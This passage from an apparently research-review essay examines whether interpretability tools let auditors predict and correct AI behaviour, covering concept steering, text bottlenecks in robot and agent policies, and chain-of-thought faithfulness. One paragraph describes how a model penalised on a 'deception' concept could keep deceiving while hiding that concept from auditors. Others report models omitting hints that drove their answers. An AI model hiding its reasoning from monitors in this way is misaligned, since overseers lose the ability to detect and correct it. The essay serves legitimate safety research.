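In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested Steerling on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. They tried to correct Steerling's mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.

Doctors had written 132 of the hazard cases, of which Steerling caught 47 and missed 85. The best of the researchers' five main settings corrected 17 misses but caused 25 new ones. Strangely, that setting switched the hazard concepts off. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant.

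Before any steering, Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. It also apparently chose its words with some randomness, so almost any change to its activations could have changed its answer. If it had guessed again on the doctors' hazard cases, flagging 36% of them as before, it would have corrected about 30 misses and turned about 30 correct answers into misses, which is very close to the random-concept result. The study gives a good reason not to rely on this kind of correction in a clinic, but it can't show whether concept steering would help a model that was competent at the task.

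Basu and colleagues report that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, which leaves about 27 of the 33,732 concepts. That is close to the 32 that the design lets through, so the figure doesn't support their suggestion that the concepts contribute almost nothing. They also describe the concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them are. A fairer test would use a task that Steerling performs well, remove the randomness, and check whether changing the named concept fixes more errors than changing a random one.

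### How far this is from a capable agent

Steerling is much less capable than the strongest agents of late 2026, which can work on a software project for hours. It was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, which would be too short to hold the record of a long task. Before instruction training, it solved 8.5% and 11% of the problems on two standard tests of short programming exercises. With up to 160 concepts per token, one full-length sequence could produce more than 650,000 concept contributions. Auditors would need summaries, and someone would have to check that the summaries kept the important contributions.

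Steerling's training ended with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, whereas strong agents also go through reinforcement learning. Guide Labs hopes to extend the design to agents and suggests writing rewards in terms of concepts, so that training shapes both what a model says and which concepts it uses to decide.

This would make the forum post's objection much more serious. Suppose a model lost reward whenever a "deception" concept became active. The model could regain the reward by becoming honest, or by continuing to deceive while its hidden state shifted just enough that the concept stayed inactive. In the second case, the information would move to the unlabelled concepts or the correction. Both models would receive the same reward, and an auditor who read only the labelled concepts could not tell them apart.

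## Written language as the bottleneck in agents and robots

Capable agents already do much of their work in text, writing plans, notes and reasoning before they act. They use ordinary words, which can name things that no fixed list of concepts would include. But text is a bottleneck only if the agent's action depends on nothing else.

### What the words screen off

Text w is a bottleneck in the strict sense if the action a depends on the observation o only through the words:

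π(a | o, w) = π(a | w)

A blindfolded driver who follows a passenger's directions meets this condition. A driver who can also see the road doesn't, however much the passenger talks. Three common designs resemble the second driver more than the first:

| Design | Path to the action | What the words screen off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with written rules | past episodes → rule → training; observation → action | nothing at the moment of acting |
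| Robot that writes a subtask, then moves | instruction and images → subtask; subtask and images → movement | the instruction |
| Language model that reasons in writing | prompt → reasoning → answer; prompt → answer | nothing |

The robot design comes closest. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that cleans kitchens in homes it never saw in training. Given an instruction ℓ such as "clean the kitchen", it writes a subtask w such as "pick up the plate" and then moves:

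π(a, w | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, w) × π(w | o, ℓ)

The movement term doesn't contain the instruction ℓ, so two instructions that lead to the same subtask in the same scene produce the same movement. The subtask is therefore a bottleneck for the instruction, but not for the observation o (the camera images and joint positions). Because the movement term contains o directly, the robot's movement can still respond to anything the cameras show.

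### Rules written from a policy's successes

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) adds written rules to an agent's training loop. After the agent plays for a while, a language model receives its highest-reward and lowest-reward episodes and writes a rule that separates them, such as "I should go south on red". The agent uses the rule to update its policy, and the cycle repeats.

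Some of the agents use Q-learning, which learns the action values Q(s, a) from experience. An ordinary update assumes that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest Q. Here it assumes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ log π_L(a | s)

π_L is the probability that a language model gives to each action after reading the rule. Suppose Q is 0.6 for east and 0.5 for south, and the rule gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7. With λ = 0.25, east scores 0.02 and south 0.41, so the rule wins. If experience raised Q for east above 0.99, east would win. The finished policy simply picks the action with the highest Q and never consults the rule.

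The researchers measured readability in a game called SaySelect. A speaker sees which two of five balls are blue and can send only numbers to a listener, who picks the balls. Any of the 120 one-to-one codes works, but people prefer "1" to mean ball 1. The readability score, from 0 to 1, is the similarity between the listener's policy and this preferred code. As a control, the researchers corrupted the rules by labelling successful episodes as failures before the language model read them.

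| Source of the rules | Reward after 500 episodes | Reward after 6,000 | Readability after 500 | Readability after 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst episodes | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Best episodes only | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted labels | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The content of the rules clearly matters. But agents with corrupted rules still scored higher on readability than agents with no rules, so part of the score probably reflects the language model's own bias towards human habits. The corrupted-rule agents also reached a reward of 0.80, so they learned to play fairly well despite the corrupted rules. Anyone who used those rules to predict their moves would often have been wrong.

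The rules can describe unfamiliar behaviour accurately. When the researchers forced the speaker to use a scrambled code, one run ended with a rule that listed all five pairs.

In a second task, agents crossed mazes in which some cells had colours that hinted at the best move. Every final rule included the hint for red, and 60% included the more complicated hint for blue. Agents with rules learned a new maze with the same colours faster than agents without them. But a language model that followed the final rules without Q-values never reached the goal in time. The model was Llama 2, which is now old, and it received only cell colours and its own previous moves, so the result understates how useful the rules are. It still shows that most of the agents' skill did not come from their rules.

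The remaining tasks were rebuilding drawings from descriptions, generating pictures of birds from captions, and choosing where a robot arm should grip a heavy paper bag. Rules improved results in all three, and corrupted rules did worse. The drawing task has a strict text bottleneck because the listener that rebuilds the drawing receives only the description. When 20 people took the listener's place, they rebuilt the drawings faster and more accurately from descriptions written under the rules than from the original ones. This is good evidence that the words had kept their ordinary meaning, and an auditor could use the same test elsewhere.

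People also learned from the rules. In a study with 50 students, those who received a rule from a similar maze solved a new one in fewer steps than those who received a map of the agent's moves or no help. However, the students did not have to predict the agent's behavior or find a fault in it. A rule written from outcomes could also easily miss that an agent acts for a bad reason. In Pong, "keep the paddle level with the ball" would separate wins from losses equally well if the agent was actually tracking its opponent instead of the ball.

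### The right word inside, the wrong object in the gripper

Vision-language-action models such as π0.5 turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the instruction decides what such a robot does. They kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach. Two of their four models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict future video. The table shows how often each model went for each object.

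| Model | Setting | Object now requested | Object originally requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four models scored at least 98% on these simulated tasks when given the original instructions. Robot datasets often pair each scene with one task, so a policy can infer the task from the picture, a shortcut much like the one in Pong.

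The models don't ignore language altogether. In a set of tasks where one scene allows ten different goals, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success from about 97% to 12% or less. Simple classifiers could also identify the newly requested object almost perfectly from the internal values of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests, because the classifiers read the values at the instruction's own words, where the object's name had just been entered.

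An auditor with such a classifier would see "BBQ sauce" and expect the robot to pick up the BBQ sauce. That prediction would be wrong at least 87% of the time in simulation, even though the classifier's reading was correct. The classifier shows that the information is present, but to predict the movement, the auditor also has to know whether the movement depends on that information. Jiang and colleagues found that instruction words contributed less to the action, by their measure, than images or the robot's own position did, but they say this doesn't establish the cause of the failure.

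Activation patching is a more direct test. Researchers run the model on a corrupted instruction but replace one layer's internal values with those it had under the correct instruction. If the predicted movement changes, that layer carries information the movement depends on. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applies this test to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with five kinds of corruption: synonyms, vaguer words, reversed directions, objects absent from the scene, and no instruction.

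Most of the measurements used a fast approximation of exact patching. In these, reversed directions had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had barely more effect than using a synonym. The approximation's correlation with exact patching was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, so the GR00T results are more reliable. Because every comparison was with the movement recorded for the original instruction, the study shows where language influences the action but not whether the model responds to it correctly.

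### Correcting what a robot writes

Some robot models write a short passage of reasoning before each movement. If the passage controls the movement, correcting the passage should correct the movement. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to recognise when a passage was going wrong and steer it towards a correct one. Another AI model judged which passages were correct.

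| Policy | Reasoning judged correct | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, driving | 75.9% → 90.0% | collisions in 300 hard clips: 15.3% → 10.7% |
| DeepThinkVLA, robot arm | claims about what it is holding: 69.3% → 90.2% | tasks completed: 78.9% → 78.3% |

The car slowed down more after statements about braking, and it made more than twice as many of these statements. But the drop in collisions is weaker evidence than it looks. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance, and the published rates imply that collisions rose slightly outside the hard set. The researchers chose the hard clips because the uncorrected car strayed furthest in them, so some improvement was likely on any second attempt.

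Correcting the robot arm's written reasoning hardly affected its performance. When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise stayed still. Some of this stillness is expected, since an arm that is still approaching an object should not close its gripper yet. A substitution test gives stronger evidence that the reasoning had little effect. Over 100 episodes, the arm completed 86% of its tasks with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. None of the differences was significant.

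In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and found that its reasoning matters a great deal. They used ten tasks that share one scene, so only language can identify the goal. In some conditions they swapped object names, changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box".

| Instruction | Reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
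| correct | the model's own | 97.3% |
| correct | names swapped | 76.5% |
| names swapped | the model's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| names swapped | written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last row, only the reasoning still contained the right goal, and it raised success by 48 points, with gains on all ten tasks. The researchers had predicted that success would remain 5 to 15 points below the first row, but it was 38 points below, so the model also relied heavily on the instruction.

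The two studies are compatible. If the instruction is correct and the scene makes the task obvious, the model can do without its written reasoning. If the scene leaves the goal unclear and the instruction is wrong, the reasoning supplies the missing fact. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene makes the goal clearer, swapping names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. To test whether the words control the action, an auditor therefore has to choose situations where nothing else supplies the answer.

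People can sometimes control a robot by changing its written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite earlier work by Zawalski and others in which using human feedback to rewrite a robot's reasoning once per attempt raised success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

### Good performance without acting on the words

Writing before every movement takes time, and the robot may not need to. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, trained matched models to write reasoning but varied whether the part that produces the movement could read it. With c for everything else the model receives and r for the reasoning, the two versions are

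π(a | c, r) and π(a | c)

In a robot-arm benchmark with altered conditions, models trained without written reasoning completed 67.6% of the tasks. Models that wrote reasoning and read it when acting completed 73.5%. Models that learned to write reasoning but couldn't read it when acting completed 72.9%, and they took 147 milliseconds per decision instead of 495 because they could skip the writing. Results in simulated driving were similar. Learning to write the reasoning apparently improved the network, and acting on the text added almost nothing.

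This makes auditing harder, because a designer who cares about speed will stop making the model's actions depend on its text. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model could still write its reasoning for people to read while it moves. That text might often be accurate, but it couldn't have influenced the movement it accompanies, so correcting the text wouldn't change the movement.

Memory was an exception. In one task, the robot has to press a button a set number of times, and the current image doesn't show how many presses it has made. The models recorded the count only in a written list of completed subtasks. They succeeded 73% to 74% of the time with the list and 8% without it. The text is therefore a bottleneck for the number of presses, and an auditor who reads the list knows the count that the robot is working from.

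### Written reasoning in language models

A language model that reasons before answering can still read its whole prompt while it answers. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three properties that the reasoning C needs to explain how the prompt P led to the answer A.

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so the text nearly determines the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer once someone has read the text.
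- Necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

A strict bottleneck is complete by construction, but ordinary written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "a Stanford professor guessed 42". If the answer changes to 42, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Jia and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and others that when reasoning models relied on hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time. These widely different rates suggest that completeness depends heavily on the model and the test.

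The share of reasoning steps that are necessary also varies between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On school-level arithmetic problems, 88% of steps were necessary for o4-mini and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The paper attributes the higher figure to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This explanation is plausible, but Grok-4 can't count as evidence for it, because its developer hadn't disclosed the training method and the paper classified the model by its behavior.

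Difficulty should also affect how much a model's answer depends on its written steps. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the calculation has to go through them. Trinh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Emmons and others on such tasks, in which forcing a wrong intermediate step into the text changed the final answer to match. On easier questions, the model may settle on an answer before the text can affect it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes work with internal probes in which models often settled on an answer early and kept writing.

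The same paper relays a warning that training can make reasoning less faithful, because a reward based only on the final answer does not directly score the reasoning text. This is compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning makes reasoning steps necessary, since a model can depend on every step it writes and still leave out the hint that led it to take those steps.

Jia and colleagues changed the training but not the reward. One of their methods prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during weight updates, so that training strengthens the model's reliance on its written reasoning. Across arithmetic with hints, code repair and general mathematics, their methods made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. However, the finished model can still draw directly on the prompt, so the training doesn't guarantee that it will rely on the written reasoning. Their measurements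 also need careful interpretation, because one of their measures of necessity ranked the two models above in the wrong order.

### Text compared with a list of concepts

| | Fixed list of concepts | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | only what the designers listed | almost anything, if the model chooses to write it |
| Performance cost | sometimes large, if the list is incomplete | small so far, mostly because the action can bypass the text |
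| Room for leakage | small with rounded values, larger with decimals | large, and often unnecessary because of the direct route |
| Reading | each value is right or wrong | easy to follow, hard to check for omissions |

Text can cover more than a fixed list of concepts, but omissions are easier to notice in a list. A concept policy has to give a value for "ball above paddle" in every frame, while a model that writes freely can leave the ball out, and the reader may not notice.

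Information could still leak through the text if the direct route were closed. The 57 yes/no concepts in Raman and colleagues' Pong policies can carry at most 57 bits. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry up to 199 bits, although grammar and sense rule out most combinations. The same fact has many possible wordings, and the choice among them may depend on something the sentence doesn't mention.

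A single passage is easier to read than all the passages from a whole task. DeepThinkVLA generates a new passage every ten steps, or 30 passages in a 300-step episode.

The robot studies don't show how much a strict text bottleneck would reduce performance, because every robot model they tested could see the scene while it moved. The reduction would probably be small where the robot needs only facts that words express exactly, such as a count of button presses. To guide a gripper, the text would have to give precise angles, and positions to within a few millimetres, many times a second. It would then amount to a list of measured quantities, much like the object lists in the Atari experiments.
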